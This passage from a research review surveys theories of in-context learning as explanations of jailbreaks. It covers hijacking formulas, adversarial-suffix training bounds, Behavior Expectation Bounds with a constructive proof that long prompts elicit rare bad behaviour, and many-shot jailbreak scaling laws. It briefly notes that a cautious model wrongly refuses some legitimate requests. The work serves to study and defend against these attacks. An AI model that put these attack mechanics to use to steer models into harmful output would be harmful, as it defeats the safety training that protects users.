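The same researchers also compared the ten most probable next tokens from prompted and fine-tuned models. Using up to eight demonstrations from each of four datasets, they either put the demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, adjusting all its weights or only part of one layer. The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than the same model did before and after its prompt was reordered. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples. On the news dataset, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and became comparable to prompting only with 512, when it reached 69%.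 Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompt may let the model recognise the task and apply what it already knows, which a network trained only on random regression tasks could not do.

This comparison is less decisive than the test of order. Versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates and for different lengths of time also shared few top tokens with one another, so low overlap does not show that two outputs come from different algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues had proposed that the prompt updates a small implicit model somewhere inside the network. Shen and colleagues could try only a few plausible locations for this implicit model, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

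Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested whether demonstrations can overcome a preference from pretraining. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine classification tasks and recorded predictions after every number of demonstrations that fitted into the context. They measured probabilities as well as accuracy, which led to a different result from Min and colleagues' experiment with random labels. When a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest LLaMA-2 model they tested, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues attribute the earlier result partly to Min and colleagues always using 16 demonstrations and testing mostly smaller models.

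The models could also learn a task that was certainly new to them. All but one did better than chance at telling which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, and no training corpus contained those messages. Real language models therefore do some of the learning that the regression theory describes.

But the models did not learn from the examples as an ideal learner would. When Kossen and colleagues swapped the labels, the models followed the swap more often than chance. They remained less certain than with the normal labels, however, and this difference levelled off with more demonstrations instead of disappearing. Arbitrary labels such as A and B were harder to learn than the normal labels and easier than the swapped ones. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but made no difference with many demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues conclude that pretraining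 leaves a lasting preference that demonstrations cannot fully override.

A regression network can also have a default from training, but in the previous section's worked example, two demonstrations at the right learning rate erased it. Preferences in real models seem harder to override. This could make some bad behaviour harder to elicit and some easier, since demonstrations that agree with a tendency in the pretraining text would presumably have less to override. None of the models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to override the preferences that post-training adds to an assistant.

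Kossen and colleagues also switched the labelling partway through the prompt, so that each model saw equal numbers of normal and swapped examples. The models favoured whichever labelling was closer to the query. The trained linear layer has no such bias, because its formula is a plain sum over the examples. Kossen and colleagues point out that what a user writes later in a prompt could override earlier text meant to keep the model well behaved.

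Later theory, such as Dragutinović and colleagues' kernel version of gradient descent, still describes networks trained on the task itself, so it does not explain how training on web text would give a model a lasting preference.

### Safety results that need no stored behaviour

The best reply to the gap argument is that regression theory has already produced useful results about safety. One theorem shows that altering a single example can force a one-layer linear transformer to give any answer, which Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) call hijacking in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. Hijacking aims for one particular output, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the model produces any unsafe output.

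The theorem follows from the formula for the trained layer, which adds up one term for each of the $M$ examples in the prompt. Suppose an attacker replaces one example with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ and wants the answer $y_{\text{bad}}$. Let $R$ be what the other examples contribute to the answer. The attacker needs

$$R + \frac{1}{M}\, y_{\text{adv}}\,(x_{\text{adv}} \cdot \Gamma^{-1} x_q) = y_{\text{bad}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M\,(y_{\text{bad}} - R)}{x_{\text{adv}} \cdot \Gamma^{-1} x_q}.$$

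This works unless the denominator is zero, which has probability zero for random inputs. The attacker can also keep any nonzero label and choose the input instead. In the example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a rate of 0.4, the layer answers 6. To make it answer 100, the attacker changes the second label from 4 to about 82.3. A person would notice that this label does not fit, but the layer, like ordinary least squares, cannot discard an outlier.

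Larger transformers are also vulnerable, but in a different way. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks of the GPT-2 design on the same regression tasks and optimised attacks against them. Altering one input was enough to move an eight-layer network's output very close to the attacker's chosen answer, while attacks that changed only labels generally had to change several. Attacks computed from the theorem made the networks' answers worse but did not produce the chosen answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between these networks and least squares. The networks come close to least squares on ordinary prompts, but these results suggest that on unusual prompts they do something other than least squares or one gradient step. Attacks often failed to transfer even between larger networks that differed only in their random seed. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues caution that such tests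 cannot show what the networks compute instead.

The theorem explains one way a context can control a model without drawing on any stored behaviour. The model relies on its examples, so whoever writes them influences the output. For this linear layer, AISI's problem of finding bad contexts is trivial to solve, because the formula gives a context for every possible output. An account of pretrained behaviour would need to explain which outputs the network tends towards, and the formula can't do that because it gives a context for all of them.

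Another result concerns a defence against jailbreaks that add a string of optimised tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but generating long suffixes for the training takes a lot of compute. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how long the training suffixes need to be.

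In the regression version of the problem, the attacker adds altered examples to the end of a prompt. Fu and colleagues limit how far the attacker can move each input, because a real attacker has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary and cannot pick arbitrary numbers. Take a linear transformer with $d$-dimensional inputs and $N$ unaltered examples per prompt. If it trains on prompts with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples and then faces an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ of them, Fu and colleagues prove that its error is at most of the order

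$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows with the square root of $M_{\text{test}}$. Doubling the length of the altered part of the training prompts is therefore enough to withstand attacks four times as long. The result assumes that suffixes are not much longer than the rest of the prompt. It is also only an upper bound, so the actual error could follow a different pattern.

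Fu and colleagues then trained five open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. When training and testing used the same attack method, the success rate correlated strongly with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30%, even for the longest attacks. It took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

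With other attack methods, the correlation was absent in several models, in some cases because the attacks almost always failed after the training. For an attack that uses another language model to write its prompts, the length of the training suffixes made little difference. Its success rate against the model Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to between 42% and 55%, with no clear trend across suffix lengths. The success rate would probably also correlate with the simpler ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so the correlation is not strong evidence for the square root in particular. But the practical conclusion, that training on short suffixes protects against much longer ones, is well supported for the attack used in training.

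Fu and colleagues connect the regression problem to language models by treating each token as a vector, so that swapping one token for another is a limited change to an input. This analogy covers the attack and the defence but not the harm. An attack in the regression problem succeeds if the answer is far from the right number, whereas an attack on a language model succeeds if the model writes a fluent answer to a dangerous question. The model gains the ability to write that answer from training that the theory does not cover.

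### Theories that come closer

Some theorists ask what a transformer with fixed weights could do if someone found the right prompt. Anwar and colleagues report a 2024 proof by Petrov and colleagues that a relatively small transformer can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy, given a suitable prompt. An earlier construction had to store all the possible functions in the weights, which made the model unrealistically large. If real models had this property of approximating any continuous function, safety training could not block every harmful prompt. But the proof relies on hand-crafted weights and extremely long prompts, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

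They add that a model's existing knowledge and skills might shorten the prompts needed, which would make pretraining important. A prompt that builds a behaviour from nothing has to specify all of it, but picking one of a thousand stored behaviours takes only about ten bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices distinguish 1,024 options. Universal approximation theory therefore describes what prompts of any length could do, while the behaviours stored by pretraining may matter more for what short prompts do in practice.

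Other theories start from training data that look more like text. Wibisono and Wang, in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, criticise the usual theories for training models on the same kind of input–label pairs used to test them. They analyse a much older type of language model, the continuous bag of words, which predicts a missing word from the other words in a sentence and ignores their order. In one example, each training sentence contains either two countries with their capitals or two countries with their currencies, along with some unrelated words. They prove that after a prompt listing countries and capitals, the model gives the next country's capital a higher probability than its currency. The model needs no learning algorithm for this, because capitals appeared together in training, so capitals in the prompt make another capital more likely.

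By the same logic, a prompt full of insults could make another insult more likely simply because insults cluster in the training text. Wibisono and Wang do not claim that transformers work this way, but their tests of LLaMA 2 show an influence of pretraining. After six examples of countries and capitals, the model named the right capital 96% of the time if it was also the country's largest city, and 58% of the time if it was not. In half of the examples, the capital was not the largest city, so the prompt made the intended relation fairly clear. Wibisono and Wang suspect that larger cities had an advantage because they appear more often in the pretraining text.

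Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning*, allow the pretraining data to differ from the task in the prompt. A hidden concept, such as "biography", determines which topics a text is likely to cover, an idea they take from the Bayesian accounts. They show that, for a one-layer transformer, suitable examples shift the output away from what was common in pretraining and towards the task. They also relate accuracy to the length of the context and to how much the pretraining data differ from the task. The shift improves the answer in their setting, but a shift from civil to hostile text could presumably work the same way.

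The theories of Wibisono and Wang and of Song and colleagues include stored patterns and a prompt that favours some of them, but no post-training. A minimal extension would be to take a network that has learned two rules, train it further until it stops using the unwanted one by default, and work out which prompts bring that rule back. Those prompts would depend on whether the further training erased the unwanted rule or only made the network less likely to use it.

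## Can a prompt be evidence about which learned behaviour to use?

A network that has stored two rules needs a way to select between them. The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats the prompt as evidence about which rule, topic or kind of text applies.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every pretraining document has a latent concept, an unobserved variable that governs how the text runs. Their example is the short biography, which tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out the concept from the text so far. Later, someone gives it the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The model infers that it is dealing with biographies and continues with "Polish". If $\theta$ stands for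 the concept and $y$ for the next token, the prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Each concept implies a prediction, and the second factor weights that prediction by how probable the concept is given the prompt. The prompt selects a concept if adding more examples shifts nearly all the weight to it.

The difficulty is that prompts do not look like pretraining documents. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples is an improbable step and can count as evidence for the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues prove that selection still works if each example carries enough information. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average amount that text from one source adds to the log-odds of that source over a rival. For a true concept $\theta^*$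 and examples of $k$ tokens, they require

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + \varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

for every other concept $\theta$. The left side is what one example contributes in favour of the true concept, and the right side bounds what the unnatural start and join can take away. If the condition holds, the log-odds against each wrong concept grow in proportion to the number of examples, and the model's top answer becomes the best one available. If two concepts are too similar to satisfy the condition, confusing them does limited damage, because they predict similar text.

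In this theory, the whole example is evidence, including the input. That would help explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. A direct test on GPT-3 gave only weak support. Replacing five short examples with five longer ones raised accuracy on a sentence-completion task from 69.8% to 70.7%.

### A small world with five concepts

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC, from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random through hidden states and emits a visible token at each one. In GINC, a hidden state pairs an entity (say, Einstein) with a property (say, nationality), and a 10-by-10 table gives the token for each pair. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly. A concept is the set of probabilities with which one property follows another.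 GINC has five equally common concepts, and each document uses only one. The pretraining set contains 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each (about 10 million in total), with a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 made-up words.

They trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers on this text, along with LSTMs, an older type of network. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, accuracy was 60%, 81% and 85% for the three transformers and 96% for the LSTM. The 12- and 16-layer transformers differed in accuracy on prompts even though they predicted held-out documents equally well.

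Three changes to the set-up made in-context learning fail. Performance did not improve with more examples when the transformer was pretrained on a single concept, or when it was pretrained on random transitions, which gave it data containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but no consistent concepts. The normally trained transformer also failed on prompts generated from five new concepts.

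Like the regression networks, these networks start from random weights, but their training data contain several behaviours to choose from. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that the latent variable can be a writing style or the weight vector of a regression task, so the standard regression model fits the same scheme with infinitely many concepts. GINC has so few concepts that the network does not need to learn anything beyond them. The finding stated in the title of *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) suggests that models pretrained on varied text are less confined to a short list of stored concepts than the GINC networks were.

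### Are language models Bayesian?

Language models are not strictly Bayesian. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model sees some coin flips and then extends the sequence, reading its own output as it continues. Its estimate of the chance of heads may change during any one run, but the average over many runs should stay at the starting value. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Language models satisfied it over short continuations but not over longer ones.

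Sensitivity to the order of examples is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it seems. Shen and colleagues used it to rule out plain gradient descent, but in GINC the examples in a prompt depend on one another through the hidden states, so even an ideal Bayesian predictor's answers could change with their order. Accuracy on GINC varied by 10 to 40 points between orderings of the same four examples.

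Kossen and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels is harder to explain. A Bayesian who gives swapped labels any prior probability, however small, should eventually become convinced of them, but the models levelled off before reaching that point. One possible explanation is that the theorem assumes the concept behind the prompt appears in the pretraining data, and consistently reversed sentiment labels may hardly occur there. Villains' dialogue certainly does, so the theory might work better for bad behaviour than for reversed labels. The theory is still an approximation, and it is useful if it predicts which prompts will shift a model and by how much.

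GINC's five concepts are equally likely from the start, and GINC has no equivalent of post-training to make one of them rare.

### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, add an unwanted behaviour with a low prior probability. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, begins with a function $B$ that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one dimension, such as politeness. The behaviour of a model $P$ after a prompt $s$ is the average score of the next sentence $s'$:

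$$B_P(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s)}\,[B(s')].$$

They then write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .$$

The mixture applies to whole texts. It is as if someone tossed a heavily weighted coin once, before the first word, to decide which part would write everything. A reader who sees only the text can update on it by Bayes' rule. If $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the weights of the two parts after the prompt, then

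$$\log\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

Alignment training makes $\alpha$ small. A prompt cannot change $\alpha$, but it can make the last term large.

The last two conditions of the set-up concern the ill-behaved part, $P_-$. It must be *distinguishable* from the other part, which means that after any number of sentences written by $P_-$, its next sentence must add more than $\beta$ to the log-odds on average. It must also be reliably bad, with an average score of at most $\gamma < 0$ after every possible prompt.

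The theorem states that for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model scores below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and that this prompt need be no longer than

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. The proof constructs the prompt in three steps:

1. Let $P_-$ write $n$ sentences. By distinguishability, $\log P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ is more than $\beta n$ on average. At least one text must reach the average, so there is a text $s$ for which $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is below $e^{-\beta n}$.
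2. After this text, the model differs from $P_-$ only through the weight that $P_+$ has left. Since scores lie between −1 and 1, the two average scores differ by at most $2 \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$.
3. With $n$ as in the theorem, the ratio $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is at most $\alpha\varepsilon/4$, which makes the difference smaller than $\varepsilon$. Since $P_-$ scores at most $\gamma$, the model scores below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

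Suppose the ill-behaved part has a weight of one in a million, so its log-odds start at −13.8. If each sentence of the prompt adds exactly 1, the weight is still only about 2% after ten sentences, but it reaches 55% at the 14th and passes 99% at the 19th. Training that made the ill-behaved part a hundred times rarer would lower the starting point by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which five more sentences would offset. The framework's most important consequence for safety is that even a very large reduction in the unwanted behaviour gives limited protection, because the prompt length needed to elicit it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

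The same arithmetic applies to other defences. If a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows by $\ln 1000 / \beta$, or about seven sentences in the example. A system prompt written in the style of $P_+$ is evidence for $P_+$ that the attacker has to outweigh, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. The model's own refusals have the same effect because they become part of the context, so an attacker who starts with a request that is too weak makes the task harder.

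### What Wolf and colleagues measured

Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an assistant model, on several hundred statements that expressed an unwanted attitude. The attitudes were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the tests did not involve dangerous information. The fine-tuned copy then wrote prompts, which the researchers gave to the ordinary chat model one sentence at a time.

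The chat model's output moved towards that of the ill-behaved copy as the prompts grew. For disagreeableness, a line fitted to the first few sentences implied a switch after about three, close to where the replies turned bad when the researchers classified them by hand. The chat model's usual system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across the experiments, the reported ranges were 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. The worked example therefore assumes a low strength for each sentence and a high prior. Even a value of 18 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ corresponds to a prior weight of about one in 66 million.

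The base version of Llama 2 gave bad replies after a single sentence, as expected of a model without alignment training. Its behaviour changed more gradually than the chat model's, and the estimate of $\beta$ was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence would be stronger evidence. If this is right, the second effect offsets some of the protection gained from the first, but an experiment on two attitudes in one pair of models cannot establish it.

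In the experiment that estimated $\beta$ directly, the ill-behaved copy wrote statements separated by plain line breaks, and the chat model stayed well behaved after reading them. Wolf and colleagues relied on this because they used the chat model as $P_+$. The prompts had a different layout in the experiment where the chat model began to behave badly. The theory has no term for layout. It implies that either kind of prompt would eventually make the model behave badly if it came from an ill-behaved component of the model, so at least one of the fine-tuned copies was probably a poor stand-in for $P_-$.

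### Does a real model split in two?

Writing a model as a mixture assumes very little, since one can divide the sources of its training text into better- and worse-behaved groups. The strong assumption is that one part of the mixture stays bad after every prompt, for as long as the text continues.

A model that returns to good behaviour nine times out of ten after any run of bad sentences can still produce any bad text with a small probability. But no prompt raises the chance of another bad sentence above 10%, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this model. The theorem's conditions also fail, because a long, uniformly bad text becomes less probable under the model by an extra factor of ten with each sentence, so no fixed $\alpha$ can represent a part that writes such texts. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with "a finite probability of being exhibited",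 within the limits of the framework, and those limits exclude models that reliably recover.

Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that the split is real. They trained a simple classifier to separate the internal representations of good and bad statements in two LLaMA models, and its accuracy averaged about 95% across 100 kinds of behaviour. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) object that earlier accounts of this type lacked direct validation. They report that two clusters described the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, better than one, three or four did. But a single, consistently polite writer would also need to represent the difference between courtesy and abuse, so separate clusters are compatible with the model's output being a mixture of two behaviours but don't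 show that it is.

### Does the evidence keep adding up?

The rules of probability guarantee that log-odds add, but the theorem also assumes that each new sentence keeps adding evidence. After nine insults in a row, a reader may learn little from a tenth, and if the evidence from each sentence shrinks quickly enough, the total never overcomes the prior. If the first sentence in the worked example adds 1 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total stays below 2, and the ill-behaved part never gets above about eight in a million. With a slower decline, the switch still happens but needs a longer prompt. If the $n$th sentence adds $1/\sqrt{n}$, for example, the switch comes at sentence 58 instead of 14. Wolf and colleagues prove that their approach still works with slower declines of this kind. Which pattern real models follow has to be measured, and a later section covers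 curves fitted to growing numbers of demonstrations, including further experiments on GINC.

A model might also discount text written to manipulate it. In the framework, a bad sentence favours $P_-$ regardless of who wrote it. But users sometimes insult well-behaved assistants too, so a model trained on conversations could learn that a user's insults are about equally probable whether or not the assistant is well behaved. Those insults would then add almost nothing to the log-odds. Bad sentences that appear to come from the assistant would still count, because they are evidence of how the assistant behaves. This may be why the layout of the prompts mattered so much in the Llama 2 experiments, though Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

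Models differ in how far they resist harmful demonstrations in the prompt. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* found that such demonstrations undid the safety training of Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B but not that of Llama models.

### Existence and ordinary use

The main theorem guarantees that a bad prompt exists but gives no estimate of how often users will come across one. A second theorem shows that *most* texts sampled from $P_-$ will misalign the model once they are long enough, provided the evidence per sentence does not vary too much. Its guarantee starts at a length at least twice that in the main theorem, which is 35 sentences or more in the worked example if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

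This still applies only to text in the style of $P_-$, and few people write to an assistant that way. Ordinary polite text favours $P_+$, so the framework predicts that most conversations make the model's good behaviour more secure. It is a theory of what determined attackers can do, and perhaps of what happens when a model has to read a long, unpleasant document.

Attackers can apply the existence result without access to $P_-$ itself. They only need some text that is far more probable under bad behaviour than under good, and the fine-tuned copies in the experiments were evidently close enough to $P_-$ to generate it. The bound is an upper limit on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may work. It no longer applies if training removes the ill-behaved part altogether, a separate problem that a later section discusses.

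### Is the weakness part of in-context learning itself?

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to any model that fits their mixture. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) makes the broader philosophical argument that language models are vulnerable to harmful prompts because of the same ability that makes them useful.

1. A language model is useful largely because it can take on new tasks from its context.
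2. In-context learning works like a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which the model optimises an objective that it builds from the prompt.
3. Real fine-tuning easily undoes safety training. In one study that Millière cites, 100 harmful question–answer pairs were enough to make a model break its rules on more than 99% of new test questions.
4. Harmful demonstrations in a prompt should therefore be able to do the same, and experiments have shown that a few of them can.
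5. So developers cannot reliably prevent this without weakening the ability that makes the model useful.

Millière thinks the problem is made worse by longer context windows, which leave more room for harmful text, and by conflicts between a developer's aims, since a helpful answer is sometimes a harmful one. Role-play prompts exploit this conflict by presenting a dangerous request as an opportunity to be kind.

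The second step is the most doubtful. It rests mainly on gradient-descent results for small networks, which Millière acknowledges may not carry over to real language models. Shen and colleagues' tests also count against it. But the argument doesn't need this step. If the prompt is evidence about which stored behaviour to use, harmful demonstrations can still bring back harmful behaviour. Millière uses the idea of stored personas to explain attacks that contain no demonstrations.

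A better objection is to the conclusion, because two abilities can share a mechanism and still respond differently to training. A model might learn from examples of translation but ignore examples of compliance with dangerous requests, provided that it can tell them apart. Some evidence suggests that training can at least partly reduce this kind of vulnerability. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues used hijacking attacks to force regression networks to give answers the attacker had chosen. They found that training the networks on such attacks, either during pretraining or afterwards, made them significantly more robust and could also protect them against stronger attacks than those used in training. These networks had no stored misbehaviour, so the result does not refute Millière, but it shows that learning from context need not make a model equally easy to manipulate in every way. The Llama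 models' resistance to harmful demonstrations suggests the same, although withstanding one attack does not make a model secure.

Millière's argument is therefore more convincing as a claim that preventing undesirable behaviour makes a model less useful than as a claim that preventing it is impossible. Telling legitimate examples from harmful ones is hard when the same passage could belong to a novel, a history lesson or an attack, and a model that errs on the side of caution will refuse some requests it should accept. Neither the philosophical argument nor the theorem establishes how many requests a model must wrongly refuse.

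Millière (2025) offers a different explanation in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, arguing that current training instils shallow habits of response and no real capacity to weigh one norm against another. People also face manipulation that sets helpfulness against caution, but they often resist it by thinking about which norm matters more in the situation. According to Millière, models trained to reason step by step had not solved the problem by then, and their reasoning might even create new vulnerabilities. But people learn from context too, so if deliberation protects them, in-context learning alone does not make a system easy to manipulate. A model that judged the purpose of a prompt could then treat a long run of harmful examples as evidence about the user's intentions rather than about its own character.

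## How does the behaviour grow as bad examples accumulate?

*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that a model becomes more likely to misbehave as a prompt includes more examples of misconduct, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. The power law describes the measurements but does not explain why the curve has this shape or how post-training shifts it. Two groups have since derived curves from the Bayesian account of in-context learning. If one of their equations is accurate, a developer could test a model on a few bad examples and calculate how many would change its behaviour, which is close to what AISI asked theorists for.

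### The Bayesian scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from a learner that knows several tasks and applies Bayes' rule after each example. Suppose there are only two possibilities, an unwanted behaviour (+) and the model's usual behaviour (−). After $n$ examples of the unwanted behaviour, the probability of another one is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}} .$$

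The priors $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the probabilities of the two behaviours before any examples. $P^+$ is the probability of a single example under the unwanted behaviour, and $P^-$ is its probability under the usual one. The efficiency coefficient $K$ lets an example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, since real examples differ in length and informativeness. The derivation treats all the examples in a prompt as identical.

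The equation is easier to read in log-odds. After $n$ examples, the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour are

$$\ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \ln\frac{P^+}{P^-},$$

so every example adds the same amount, as in the simplest case of Wolf and colleagues' framework. With enough examples the unwanted behaviour has nearly all the weight, and $p(n)$ settles at $P^+$.

Post-training could change any of these parameters, and the effect would depend on which one it changed. In a hypothetical case, the unwanted behaviour has a prior of 1%, $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.1$ and $K = 0.25$. The table shows what happens if post-training changes only one parameter.

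| Change | Examples until the behaviour has half the weight | Examples needed to go from 10% to 90% of the weight | Probability after very many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 8 | 90% |
| Prior falls to 0.01% | 16.8 | 8 | 90% |
| $K$ falls to 0.125 | 16.7 | 16 | 90% |
| $P^+$ falls to 0.4 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 40% |

A lower prior delays the switch without making it more gradual. Lower efficiency stretches the whole curve. Only a lower $P^+$ limits how much of the behaviour a very long prompt can elicit, so safety depends heavily on which of these parameters post-training changes.

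### Fitting the curve

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on GINC, the synthetic text that Xie and colleagues generated from five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers (8 to 114 million parameters) on it. They then prompted each transformer with a growing number of short sequences from one of the five hidden Markov models and recorded the probability it gave to the correct last token. The transformers with one or two layers did not learn from the examples, so the comparison covers the five larger ones.

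They fitted four curves to the results: the Bayesian law, a power law, a "bounded" power law that also levels off for very short prompts, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of $n$. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average probability, so 0.05 is an error of about 5%.

| Curve | Error when fitted to all the data | Error when predicting the rest from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
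| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

When fitted to all the data, the four curves do about equally well, with the Bayesian one slightly behind. Its advantage is in extrapolation, which is what a developer would want it for, but that advantage is fragile. When the fit used the first 10% of each curve instead of 5%, the power law had a slightly lower average error (0.042 against 0.044). The advantage also depends on using the simplified Bayesian law above, in which the alternatives to each task share parameters. A version with a separate probability for every pair of sources had an extrapolation error of 0.182, the worst of all.

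The fitted parameters make sense. The priors were roughly equal for the five sources, which were equally common in pretraining, and $K$ was larger for longer examples. This is better evidence for the Bayesian reading than the errors are, because the fitting procedure didn't force the priors to match the training data.

The curves are even harder to tell apart on real models. Arora and colleagues gave seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, prompts with as many examples as would fit. The tasks included two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. The curves' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove that language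 models are Bayesian.

The averages also combine tasks with very different errors. The Bayesian law's error was between 0.01 and 0.11 for the personality questionnaires. It was highest for the harmful requests, where a safety team would most want accurate predictions, ranging from 0.19 to 1.21. The other curves did about as badly on those requests. Part of the reason may be that the error is relative to the average probability, which is small in a model that usually refuses.

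### Does post-training lower only the prior?

To imitate post-training, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the GINC networks on text from one of the five sources. They then put examples from the other four in the prompt to test whether context could bring back what fine-tuning had suppressed. The amount of fine-tuning ranged from 1% to 100% of five passes through the pretraining data.

After light fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted strongly towards the favoured source, but the probabilities within each source stayed about the same, so examples could still bring back the other four sources. The prior moved abruptly beyond some threshold, which was higher for larger networks. With enough fine-tuning, the per-example probabilities of the four disfavoured sources also fell, and the examples lost their effect. In this experiment, the claim that post-training changes only the prior therefore holds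 only for lighter fine-tuning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed more, lowering the per-example probabilities for all five sources, including the favoured one. The curves also fit less well as training went on. In the fine-tuning experiment, the Bayesian law's average error rose from 0.03 with the least fine-tuning to 0.11 with the most, so its parameters are least reliable for the most fine-tuned networks.

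Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning falls below the threshold because developers spend little compute on it relative to pretraining. Post-training accounts for about 0.7% of Olmo 3's tokens, which would be near the low end of the range in this experiment. But real post-training includes preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and the DPO result is a reason to doubt that the share of tokens alone determines whether a model falls below the threshold.

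Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar contrast between short and long fine-tuning without fitting any Bayesian curve. They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The share of omitted expansions in the networks' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. But the networks could still interpret an omitted expansion when it appeared earlier in a sequence, and predicted an ordinary continuation almost as well as theoretically possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps, as noise in the weight updates slowly altered the networks. A transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed the same two timescales.

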